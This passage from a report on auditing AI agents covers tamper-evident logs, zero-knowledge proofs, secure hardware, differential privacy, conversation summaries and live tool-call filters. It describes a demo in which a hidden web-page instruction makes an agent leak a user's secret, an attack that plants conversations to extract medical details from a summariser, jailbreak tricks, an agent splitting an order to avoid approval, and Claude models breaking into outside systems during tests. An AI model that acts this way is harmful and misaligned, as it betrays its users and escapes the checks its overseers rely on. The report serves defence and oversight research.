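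The Flight Recorder also lets an operator reveal three events out of a thousand by handing over only their decryption keys. It derives each event's key from a batch key, and each batch key from one master secret. An authority that obtains a batch key can therefore read the entire batch. This complicates erasure too, because deleting an event's key achieves nothing while the operator can derive it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the operator must destroy or replace the batch key, but the operator could also derive that key again from the master secret. An independent random key for each event would take up more space but be much easier to delete. The log also keeps a plain hash of the content, so someone can guess the content and check the guess against the hash, despite the encryption.

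Nguyen and Husain's log can reveal some suspicious patterns without showing any content. It flags a request that reads private data from two university offices, which could be an attempt to compile a profile of a student. Some legitimate tasks look the same, so the system records the flag for later review and does not block the request.

Ojewale and colleagues use a hash chain to record decisions about a model as well as the model's actions. In their example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators need to know which version was running, what instructions it had and who approved it. A supplier that won't share its full records can publish signed references containing hashes and a few harmless fields, so the bank's auditor can confirm that the supplier's records and the bank's belong together. Ojewale and colleagues caution that the trail shows the order of events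 but not that one caused another.

As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically but does not prescribe a method for protecting the records. The Act does not require any of this cryptography, although Hood claims that Article 12 demands "cryptographically verifiable provenance".

### An operator with two versions of the log

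An operator could keep two logs, one recording that the agency ordered the "best available seat" and the other that it ordered the "lowest fare", and show each to a different auditor. Both logs can be internally consistent and produce valid proofs, so the auditors will notice only if they compare root hashes.

Independent witnesses can make this comparison routinely. A witness signs a root only if it extends the last one it saw, and auditors reject roots without a signature from a witness they trust. Witnesses see the log's size, its root and some hashes, which reveal roughly how busy the log is but nothing about individual users. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering records with several transparency services when one might be compromised. With either safeguard, the deception works only if the witnesses or services cooperate with the operator.

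A blockchain can play the same role, since everyone who reads it should see the same root. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the system logged one event per second and anchoring was working normally, an attacker who took over the system could rewrite at most the last 100 seconds undetected. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds but cost ten times as much.

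Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain lets companies settle a dispute without first agreeing on an intermediary. This helps companies that don't know each other, but an auditor still has to learn from another source which blockchain address belongs to the agency, and still needs the content and proofs from whoever stores them. The researchers did not test blockchain anchoring against witnesses or a timestamping service, and they acknowledge that a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for companies that already agree on an auditor. An agency and an airline that trade every day could exchange signed roots instead.

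Anchoring can also harm privacy, even though the published value reveals no content. The Flight Recorder's anchors include the time and a blockchain address that identifies the agent. If each user had a personal agent with its own address, anyone could see when that agent was active, and nobody could delete the record. A deployer can avoid this by publishing one root for all its users.

### Stolen keys, false entries and missing entries

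Someone who steals the operator's signing key can write a complete false history with valid signatures. Copies of earlier roots held elsewhere still protect the entries they cover, but nobody can trust entries written after the theft. Operators can keep the key in special hardware, replace it regularly and publish roots often. The SCITT standard by Birkholz and colleagues also requires participants to avoid using one key for several purposes. Nguyen and Husain's design does not follow this rule, because it signs log entries with the key used to issue agents' certificates. A thief could therefore forge both identities and history.

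A more basic problem is that an entry can be false from the start. If a travel agency orders the best available seat and immediately records "lowest fare", every proof will confirm that the entry is unchanged. Comparing the entry with the airline's copy of the order can reveal the discrepancy. If both companies registered their records at the time, neither could have changed its version without detection after the customer complained.

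The companies can automate this comparison by using the same salt, so that matching records have matching commitments. But then anyone who sees both logs can link the two entries. Separate salts prevent this, which protects the many bookings that are never disputed. In a dispute, an auditor can still compare the records, but this takes more work because both companies must first open their commitments.

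An action that the agency never logged leaves no trace in its log. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their design does not aim to guarantee a complete log, because an agent that bypasses the recorder leaves no record to protect. They suggest that special hardware could prove that the agent's tool calls pass through an unmodified recorder, but they have not built this.

Counterparties can also help ensure that actions are registered. The SCITT standard advises recipients to reject statements without a receipt from a service they trust. An airline could likewise refuse to sell a ticket until the agency's agent presents a receipt, so the agency could not place the order without registering it. Card statements provide another independent list of purchases. Neither method works if the agency and the airline collude, or if the agent's action involves nobody who keeps records.

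## Checking records without reading them

An auditor who opens a commitment reads the whole record behind it. An auditor checking whether a user approved a purchase therefore also learns what the user bought, from whom and for how much. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes a better aim, structured transparency, which a system achieves to the extent that it enforces rules, agreed in advance, about who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is an old example, because the handler learns whether a bag contains explosives without learning what else is inside.

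Ordinary documents usually reveal more than a check requires. A driving licence proves its holder's age, but also shows their name and address. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. There is also a copy problem, because anyone who receives a copy of a log can use it for other purposes. Giving all the records to a trusted overseer solves both problems, but someone then has to monitor the overseer.

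Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts. For an audit of the rule that an agent needs approval for purchases above 200 euros, they would mean:

- Input privacy: the auditor can check the purchases without seeing them.
- Output privacy: nobody can work back from the published result to one user's purchases.
- Input verification: the purchases come from the real log.
- Output verification: the auditor can tell that the agreed check ran correctly.
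- Flow governance: nobody can change the question without the consent of the people it concerns.

No single method provides all five. Signatures and tamper-evident logs help with input verification, and four other methods cover much of the rest:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Whom to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hidden records and an exact rule | Proof that the records follow the rule | Often, whoever set up the proof system | Heavy computation for each proof |
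| Secure hardware | Encrypted records and the auditor's program | The program's result | The chip's maker and whoever checked the program | Special machines |
| Differential privacy | Records from many users | Approximate counts | Whoever adds the noise | Small numbers become useless |
| Automated summaries | Users' conversations | Descriptions of large groups | The operator and its models | A model has to read every conversation |

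### Proving that a log follows a rule

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a log follows a rule without revealing any entries. The deployer and the auditor first write the rule as a circuit, which is a fixed series of calculations. For each purchase, the circuit would check:

amount ≤ €200, or (approval signature valid, and approved price = amount, and approval time < purchase time)

The purchases, approvals and salts are private inputs that only the deployer's software reads. The public inputs are the log's root hash, the number of entries, and the public key for checking approvals. The software computes a short proof, which the auditor checks against the public inputs. The auditor learns that every purchase in the log complied, but not what anyone bought. If any purchase broke the rule, the deployer has no practical way to produce a valid proof.

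Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, built a system called zk-MCP for agents that communicate through the Model Context Protocol. They want agents to be able to audit each other's usage and messages, for example to check a bill. An audit has four steps:

1. During a session, the agent keeps each message and notes its type.
2. Afterwards, it counts the messages of each type and computes a hash of every message.
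3. It produces a proof that the counts and hashes come from the same messages, and that each message has the right format and exactly one known type.
4. It sends the counts, hashes and proof to an independent audit service, which accepts them or records a violation.

Jing and Qi also describe proofs of how many tokens an agent used and whether its output was authentic, which would be more useful for billing. But the circuit they present and benchmark only counts message types. It handles eight types and messages of up to 64 bytes, too short for most real tool calls.

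They tested the circuit with between 1 and 512 messages. The time to set up the system and produce a proof grew faster than the number of messages, while the time to check a proof stayed roughly constant. They then ran eight-message sessions with three language models and reported an overhead below 4.14% of communication costs. The paper attributes this figure to producing proofs in some places and to checking them in another, so it isn't clear what the 4.14% measures. The agent computes the proof after the session, so its messages aren't delayed. But tests with eight messages reveal little about the overhead for an agent that exchanges thousands of long messages a day.

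The published hashes are also a weak point because they are unsalted. Each message in the circuit seems to contain only its type, so anyone could hash the eight possible messages and compare the results with the published hashes to learn the type of every message in order, even though the audit is supposed to reveal only the totals.

A trusted authority gives the agents and the audit service the keys for making and checking proofs. In many such systems, the authority could forge proofs if it secretly kept the random numbers used to create the keys.

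#### Rules that fit in a proof

A circuit can compare a price with a limit, add up a month's spending, or check that a seller is on an approved list or that an approval came before a payment. It can't check a rule such as "the agent must not give misleading advice", because nobody knows how to write "misleading" as a series of calculations. Whether advice is misleading depends on what the words meant, what was true, and what the user already knew.

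A deployer could instead prove that a particular language model had classified the advice as not misleading. But *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) points out that the standard cryptographic tools suit structured data and don't readily handle questions of meaning, and that running generative models under cryptographic protection takes a lot of computation. Even an efficient proof would only show how the model classified the advice, and that classification could be wrong.

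A narrower rule is sometimes enough. If the log had a field recording whether the agent had described a ticket as refundable, a circuit could compare that field with the fare conditions and catch one common kind of misleading advice.

### Running the auditor's program on sealed logs

The alternative is to let a program read everything but release only its answer. This requires a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look into. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, explain how current processors from Intel and AMD, and graphics chips such as Nvidia's H100, provide this. An audit could run as follows:

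1. The auditor writes a program, and the log's holder inspects it.
2. The computer loads the program into protected memory.
3. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The log's holder checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the inspected program, and sends the program the key to the encrypted log.
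5. The program reads the log and releases its result, such as "three purchases lacked approval".

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for safety tests of AI models. The developer doesn't have to reveal the model, and the auditor doesn't have to reveal the test questions, which the developer could otherwise use to cheat. The design also requires the environment to keep nothing between runs. An audit of logs needs the same rule, or an earlier user's data could end up in a later result.

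Secure hardware can run a language model, so it can handle questions that a zero-knowledge proof can't. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* proposes running generative models this way. A model could read the conversation that preceded a purchase and judge whether the agent misled the user, and the auditor would see only the verdict. The attestation would show which model gave the verdict, but not that the verdict was right.

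Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes a related gap. If a company keeps its program secret, an outsider can confirm that a program with a certain hash is running, but not that it behaves as promised. Imamura proposes running automated checks of the source code inside secure hardware too, and linking their results to the finished program. Outsiders can then rely on the checks without reading the code, but a flaw the checks miss will stay hidden.

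#### An investigation that never reveals the secret

Shiina and colleagues built a system called CORDE, in which an agent runs inside secure hardware and must declare anything derived from the user's data before sending it out. The declaration records the exact content, the recipient and the reason in a tamper-evident log that the user can read.

In a demonstration with invented data, a user tells an agent a secret and asks it not to pass the secret on. Later the user asks for a café's opening hours. A web page the agent reads contains a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address without mentioning it, and the agent obeys. Its answer contains only the opening hours, but the declaration log shows what it sent. The user complains to the provider without repeating the secret. A second agent then examines the saved messages inside the secure hardware and reports that the web page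 caused the leak. This report also has to go through the declaration log, so the user can check that it doesn't contain the secret.

This is close to what an investigation of the flight dispute would need. The investigating agent could read the whole conversation and report only that the booking agency's agent dropped the price limit. But CORDE didn't prevent the leak, and the user has to read the log to notice it.

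On a set of tasks with many calls to outside services, declarations added about 0.5% to the time each task took. This figure covers only the declarations, because Shiina and colleagues compared CORDE with the same system without declarations. They assume that the provider won't do anything that leaves suspicious traces, such as declaring a message in a code that only the provider can read.

#### Services already in use

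Shiina and colleagues list Microsoft's Azure among the services that already run models in secure hardware. OpenAI is testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of companies. According to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the service processes prompts in an isolated hardware environment, and Apple uses a similar approach for Siri requests that it handles in the cloud.

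A provider that can't see what its customers do can't detect abuse. Two services introduced in 2026 address this by letting software check stored records and report very little. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse that becomes visible only across several interactions. The records stay with the customer, or with OpenAI in a form that only the customer's keys can decrypt. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but not the content. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

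Anthropic's version requires companies that use its most capable models to keep prompts and responses for 30 days in their own cloud storage. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software occasionally scans these records for signs of sophisticated attacks, for 15 minutes at a time. The customer gets a detailed alert, and Anthropic gets one too but can't open the records.

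These services show that a provider can look for patterns across many records without its staff reading them. So far they mainly benefit businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, so it would not protect someone who uses a personal account to book a flight.

#### When the hardware fails

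Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from the hardware's protected memory, often by observing how long operations take or which parts of memory a program uses, and sometimes by tampering with the machine. Manufacturers have fixed many of these flaws, but researchers have then found others. CORDE's security claims depend on the hardware working and don't cover attacks based on timing.

A deployer under investigation has the best opportunity to attack the machine used for the audit if it runs that machine in its own data centre. Someone who extracts a chip's signing key may also be able to issue false attestations for programs that never ran. An auditor can reduce the risk by using a machine that belongs to someone other than the deployer, and by not putting years of logs from millions of users in one place.

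### Counting incidents with deliberate errors

Regulators often want a total, such as how many users' agents bought something without approval last month, rather than the details of one case. But exact totals can reveal what one user's agent did. If the total is 340 for all users and 339 for all users except Anna, then Anna's agent bought something without approval.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006. A method *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one user's data, and for any set *S* of possible results:

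P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect better. With ε = 0.5, adding or removing Anna's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Anna's agent was among the 340 could be at most 62% sure after seeing the result.

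The operator can add noise to a count before publishing it, drawn from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the most that one user can change the count, divided by ε. If each user counts at most once and ε is 0.5, the scale is 1/0.5 = 2. The probability that the noise exceeds *t* in either direction is then e^(−*t*/2), which falls to 5% when *t* is about 6, so the published count will be within about 6 of the true count in 95% of cases.

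If there were 340 incidents, the published number will usually lie between 334 and 346, an error of less than 2%. If there were 3, it will usually lie between −3 and 9, a range too wide to be useful. Even if there were none, the noise alone would produce a figure of 3 or more about 11% of the time. A regulator could use this method to follow a common problem, but not to notice a rare and serious one.

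The size of the error also depends on the limit of one incident per user. If a single user's agent could add up to ten incidents, the scale would have to be 20, and the error would usually be at most 60 in either direction. Agents can take thousands of actions a day, so an operator who counts actions has to limit each user's contribution or accept very large errors.

Adding noise takes almost no computation. But whoever adds it needs the true data first, so differential privacy protects users from the readers of a report, not from the deployer. It also can't settle an individual dispute, because it is designed to hide each person's contribution.

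### Summaries of what people do with AI

A count only answers a question that somebody thought to ask. Anthropic built Clio partly to find uses and problems that nobody had anticipated. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Clio groups similar answers and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
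3. A model writes a title and a summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.
5. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, which analysts can browse without seeing the conversations.

To test the privacy of this process, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate material from 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the original conversations scored 1 or 2. After the first step, this fell to about 1.5%. Almost all the final summaries scored 5, and the rest scored 4. The rating model was 98% accurate on a separate set of difficult examples.

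Clio was also cheap and fairly accurate. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices. In a test with almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. It assigned 84% correctly when the artificial conversations were about harmful topics.

Clio has also found abuse that wasn't visible in single conversations. For instance, Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam designed to rank highly in search engines. Anthropic has to identify accounts to ban them, and it says that for safety work it uses a different version of Clio, whose results a small number of authorised staff can trace to individual accounts. This version protects privacy less than the one Tamkin and colleagues tested, because it searches many people's conversations without prior suspicion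 and can then identify some of them.

#### An attack on Clio

Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Tamkin and colleagues write that its detailed descriptions make such a guarantee difficult to apply, so they rely on several imperfect layers of protection. Their test measured accidental leaks, but an attacker can try to cause a leak deliberately.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to find out what illness that person discussed. Suppose Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations. The attacker submits 49 that mention these details, so Clio keeps the group only if the person's own conversation joins it. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to include the illness in its summary.

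The attack targeted artificial medical conversations mixed in with real conversations from a public collection. It recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted conversations, and its answers were almost never wrong. The model meant to remove private information missed major leaks. In larger collections of up to 100,000 conversations, the attack succeeded less often but was just as precise.

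Anthropic, which has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights", considers such an attack possible but impractical. In 2026 it let groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each study about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) argues that an attacker would not know the sampling period in advance, and that the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected and then get past automated and human review. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published summaries and failed.

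Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't rule out their attack, because it didn't consider that outside researchers or their acquaintances might plant conversations. They are right, since the specialists worked from finished summaries and the attack begins before the sample is taken. Anthropic is probably also right that the attack would be very difficult against its real traffic, but that difficulty depends on the amount of traffic and on keeping the sampling period secret. The attack would become easier if many more researchers knew when a study was going to run.

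#### Successors with a mathematical guarantee

*Urania* (2025) produces summaries like Clio's, but with differential privacy. A model extracts keywords from each conversation. The system then groups the conversations and selects common keywords, using methods that add noise, and writes the final summaries from those keywords only. This limits how much one person's conversation can affect the result, no matter how many other conversations an attacker plants or what instructions they contain.

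*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) used Urania to study conversations with Google's image generator Nano Banana without the researchers being able to view them. It reports that in earlier tests, evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without privacy protection, so the privacy guarantee doesn't necessarily make summaries worse. But Urania has to leave out anything rare, so its summary would probably not mention a new fault that affected only three users' agents. Clio was meant to find surprises of this kind.

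*SHIP* (2026) releases structured data with the same kind of guarantee, which makes it easier to see how attributes occur together. For agents, the data could show whether unapproved purchases are more common with a particular tool.

Google has combined several of these methods in a system already in use. According to *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), users' devices encrypt their data and specify which processing steps they allow. Language models summarise the data inside secure hardware, and the system adds noise before releasing any results. Outsiders can verify that it follows these steps. Users no longer have to trust Google to add the noise, but they still have to trust the hardware.

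### Who asks, how often, and about which records

All of these methods protect the records from the person asking the question, but none of them ensures that the question is acceptable. A sealed program could read every user's log and report only whether each person had planned to attend a protest, and this would still be mass surveillance. Someone other than the questioner therefore has to approve each question.

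The same technique can also serve very different purposes. Clubic's *Cet outil d'Anthropic permettra à votre patron de surveiller votre travail* describes a product that summarises for employers how a team uses Claude. It hides names by default, but a company can choose to show them, and the system then logs each time someone reveals a name. Conversations about health, politics, religion or union activity appear only in overall totals, and employers can't switch this off. These limits are sensible, but a summary of a team of six is much more personal than one of 250,000 conversations.

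A badly worded question can also produce a false answer that nobody notices. Anthropic warns in its appendix that if researchers ask Claude to criticise something in every conversation, it will find a fault even where there is none. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford group because it suspected that a badly phrased question had made them misleading. Anthropic had its partners test their questions on public conversations first, but some questions that worked well there failed on real Claude conversations. Such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind the results.

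#### When harmless answers add up

Answers that are each harmless can together reveal a secret. Suppose an auditor may ask only yes-or-no questions about the price of a purchase of up to €1,000. The answer to "Was it more than €500?" reveals little, but ten such questions, each halving the remaining range, are enough to find the price to the nearest euro. A perfect zero-knowledge proof for each answer would not prevent this.

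Leaving out small groups doesn't always hide them either. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a report on 100 conversations shows low frustration in 70% and medium in 29%, and leaves out the "high" category because it is too small. Readers can still work out that the missing category contains one conversation. Anthropic doesn't consider this harmful unless it helps to expose a person or small group.

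Differential privacy makes the problem measurable because the values of ε for each question add up. Twenty questions with ε = 0.5 each have a total of 10, which allows the probability of a set of answers to change by a factor of about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak. If an operator added fresh noise each time someone repeated a question, the average of 100 answers, rounded to a whole number, would give the exact count more than nine times out of ten. An operator can prevent this by giving the same answer to a repeated question and refusing new questions once the total reaches a limit. But a regulator who reaches the limit with routine statistics can't then use the same data to investigate an emergency.

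#### A valid proof about a false record

Like tamper-evident logs, these methods can't detect an entry that was false from the start. In zk-MCP, for instance, the audit service checks an agent's proof against hashes that the same agent supplied.

Secure hardware does make it easier to compare records from different companies. In the flight dispute, the agency and the airline could each send their version of the order to a sealed program, which would check both against the commitments made at the time and report only whether they matched. Neither company would have to show the order to the auditor. If the records differed, the auditor would know that at least one was false, but would need other evidence to find out which.

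## Monitoring agents while they act

Comparing the agency's records with the airline's can show who caused the business-class booking, but by then the customer has paid for it. A live check examines an action before it takes effect. If the user has set a limit of $300, a filter can compare an order for $900 with that limit, hold the order and prompt the user for a decision. The filter needs the order only during the comparison, so it can delete the orders it allows and keep a record only of those it stops.

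If a filter keeps no record of the orders it checks, investigators have nothing to read when it wrongly allows one, and nobody can run a better filter over last month's orders. A live check therefore supplements a short activity log.

Chan and colleagues think live monitoring is best suited to enforcing clear rules, such as limits on an agent's tools, caps on usage and bans on leaking sensitive data. They suggest pausing any action that would have unusually large effects until the deployer confirms that the user approves, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. Users could also ask for a person to review any decision to stop their agent.

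Some problems show up only when many agents are compared. If sellers' agents collude, each agent's prices may look normal on their own. A monitor could track how closely the prices move together. It would need to store prices and agent identifiers for a while, but not conversations.

### Where the check runs

| Place | What the check can see | What it exposes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's device | Whatever passes through the device | Nothing, unless it sends alarms elsewhere | The user can switch it off |
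| Deployer | Instructions, tool calls and results | Nothing new to the company, but its staff may open flagged cases | One company can search everybody |
| Service provider | Requests to its own service | Nothing new, unless it demands more context | It can't compare a request with the user's instruction |

A check on the device can protect users from an agent that an attacker has hijacked, but it does little to protect other people from the user. A service provider such as a bank can do more to protect other people, because a scammer can't switch off its filter. But the bank sees only the payment, not the conversation that led to it, so it has a reason to ask for the conversation to judge the payment better. Most checks belong with the deployer because it has the most context, which is also why its filters need the tightest limits on what they keep.

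Checks that run on the user's device are fast but not very good at telling attacks from harmless activity. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a design for browser agents that splits the checking between the device and the cloud. In tests, a simple local filter blocked 13.1% of the samples in about 0.06 milliseconds and left the rest to a model in the cloud and a final set of fixed rules. Together the layers intercepted 99.1% of attacks. But about two thirds of the samples were attacks, while nearly everything in ordinary use is harmless, so a local filter that only blocks would send almost all of the user's activity to the cloud. A local filter that could clear the obviously harmless actions and send only the doubtful ones would protect privacy better.

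### A check before each tool call

Aegis, which Nian and colleagues use to show that such checks are practical, sits between an agent's decision to use a tool and the tool itself. It works like this:

1. The agent's model decides to call a tool, for example to send an email, and Aegis intercepts the call.
2. Aegis extracts all the text from the call's inputs, including text nested inside other data.
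3. It scans the text for signs of risk and compares the call with rules that the operator has set.
4. It allows the call, blocks it, or holds it until a human reviewer decides.

In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers chose, including prompt injection and data theft. It also wrongly blocked six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds, while a language model usually takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

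Aegis stores the tool's name, the full inputs, the output, the time and the decision for every call it intercepts, including those it allows, in a signed hash chain. Nian and colleagues count this as a benefit because the check produces evidence for later audits. But steps 1 to 4 would work just as well if the operator kept only the few fields its rules require.

The delay is probably the most reliable of these results. The attack test is too small and selective to show how well Aegis would stop real attackers. A filter that misses 6% of attacks would stop all 48 in a random sample about one time in twenty. The researchers also picked the attacks, rather than sampling them at random, to test a tool they had built themselves, whereas a real attacker would study the filter and look for a gap. Six false alarms in 500 harmless calls are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 2.6%. Those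 calls were also routine, such as database queries and file reads, and an agent negotiating a refund may well look more suspicious.

Two other systems show how a filter's strictness changes its errors. *Parallax* (2026) tested one filter at two settings. Agent-Sentry, described in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), applies a classifier and fixed rules first, then sends only ambiguous cases to a language model.

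| System | Attacks stopped | Harmless cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 48 of 48 | 6 of 500 |
| Parallax, default setting | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Parallax, strictest setting | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |
| Agent-Sentry | 94.3% | 4.9% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The two Parallax rows are comparable, though, and blocking the last three attacks meant also blocking more than a third of the harmless calls. The three attacks looked harmless: one deleted a temporary file, one sent data to a plausible address, and one ran a command that the filter classified as read-only.

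Agent-Sentry also has a privacy drawback that the table doesn't show. It recognises suspicious behaviour by comparing it with earlier legitimate runs, which someone must have recorded.

A filter that checks each call separately can miss harm spread over several steps. For example, an agent could split a €300 order into two purchases of €150 to avoid asking for approval. To catch this, the filter needs a record of the first purchase when it checks the second. A running total for each seller would be enough, and the filter could delete it at the end of the day. *AgentTrust* (2026) presents a filter with detectors for seven kinds of multi-step attack, but states that its tests use single calls and so can't measure how much those detectors help.

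### What false alarms cost

A false alarm rate of 1.2% sounds low, but harmful calls are rare. Suppose agents make a million calls, of which 10 are harmful, and the filter catches all 10:

- False alarms: 999,990 × 1.2% ≈ 12,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 10 / 12,010 ≈ 0.08%

A reviewer would have to open about 1,200 cases to find one harmful call. Reviewing all the alarms at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours. Reviewers already struggle with far better odds, or at least with fewer alarms. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important signals, and 71% report burnout.

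A second check could look only at the flagged calls. If it erred on 1% of them, independently of the first check, it would leave about 120 false alarms and very probably still flag all 10 harmful calls. Roughly one alarm in 13 would be real, and reviewing all the alarms would take about 11 hours.

Most of that improvement depends on the two checks making independent errors. If the same odd phrasing confuses both, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes. If the second check also flagged 30% of the calls that the first wrongly flagged, 3,600 false alarms would remain. Two filters trained on similar data in a similar way are unlikely to make independent errors, so an operator has to measure how often they fail together.

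Each false alarm that reaches a reviewer exposes the data of someone who did nothing wrong, so the false alarm rate also measures intrusion. In the example, a single check would send 12,000 innocent calls to human reviewers, while two independent checks would send 120. The intrusion is smaller if reviewers see only the fields needed to apply the rule.

The filter can often send its alarms to the user instead of a stranger, so a false alarm is somewhat annoying but doesn't reduce the user's privacy. This works well when the agent may have misunderstood its user or followed an attacker's instructions, but it is useless when the user is the one doing harm. Repeated false alarms also wear people down. At a false-alarm rate of 1.2% per call, an agent that makes 50 harmless calls in a task has about a 45% chance of interrupting its user at least once.

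### Cheap checks first

The best evidence on staged checking comes from a related problem: stopping people from getting AI models to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic runs classifiers to prevent this in its Claude models. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

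The new version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), increases computation by only about 1%. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula that turns a language model's activations (the numbers it produces as it processes text) into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with a mid-sized open model, it needs about 20,000 times fewer calculations per token than even a small separate classifier would. A second model reads the exchange only if the score passes a threshold, and the final decision combines both scores.

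During a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second-stage model, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Frequent false alarms from the probe are acceptable because they lead to another check rather than a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues also looked at whether the stages miss the same attacks. On jailbreak attempts, two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other more closely than the probe's scores agreed with the larger classifier's. This suggests that the probe picks up different signals, and combining it with the larger classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. These results support using different kinds of check, but they don't show that the checks' false alarms are independent.

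The research also shows that classifiers work better with context. Some attackers had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so its answers looked harmless unless the classifier also saw the question. A classifier that read both the question and the answer more than halved the rate of serious successful attacks. A service provider that sees only an agent's final request lacks context in the same way as a classifier that sees only the answer. The probe would be even harder for a service provider to use, because only the company that runs the model can read its activations.

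These results may not carry over to everyday agents. Weapons are a narrow subject, and nearly everyone agrees what to block, but whether a purchase is harmful can depend on what the user wanted. Even if false alarms are rare on average, a few people can get many of them. In a reply quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that missing very few biological threats means having "significant false positives", and says that biologists joke about how restrictive the classifiers are. If a human reviewed each of those alarms, biologists would lose much more privacy than other users.

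Stored records can also be searched in stages. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, largely from its own testing and training, after Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had found only three because it left out some tests that also had internet access. Anthropic could correct that mistake because it had kept the transcripts, which is a good reason for a company to keep records of its own experiments but a much weaker reason to keep everyone's travel bookings.

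### More monitoring where more is at stake

Checking everything equally is expensive and intrusive. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets, and should choose based on risk instead. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on a loan application. Chan and colleagues suggest monitoring trading agents at least as strictly as human traders.

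For a personal assistant, the level of checking could depend on the action. Looking up a café's opening hours might need no check beyond the agent's ordinary permissions. A small purchase might need a price check, and a $5,000 transfer might need the user's explicit approval. Basing the level of checking on the user would be much worse, because the deployer would have to profile people to decide whom to watch.

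High-stakes tasks are often the most private. An agent that arranges medical treatment or negotiates a debt can do serious damage, so monitoring based on risk will be strictest for tasks that involve illness and money trouble. Stricter monitoring should therefore mean more reliable checks and more questions to the user, but not automatically more stored records or more people reading them.

#### Random samples

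Another way to save effort is to examine a random share of actions. Srikumar and Nguyen mention that network security teams do this when they log, for instance, one data packet in 1,000. If reviewers examine a share *p* of all calls and recognise every violation they see, the probability of finding at least one of *n* violations is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Violations | Chance that a 1% sample includes at least one |
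|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

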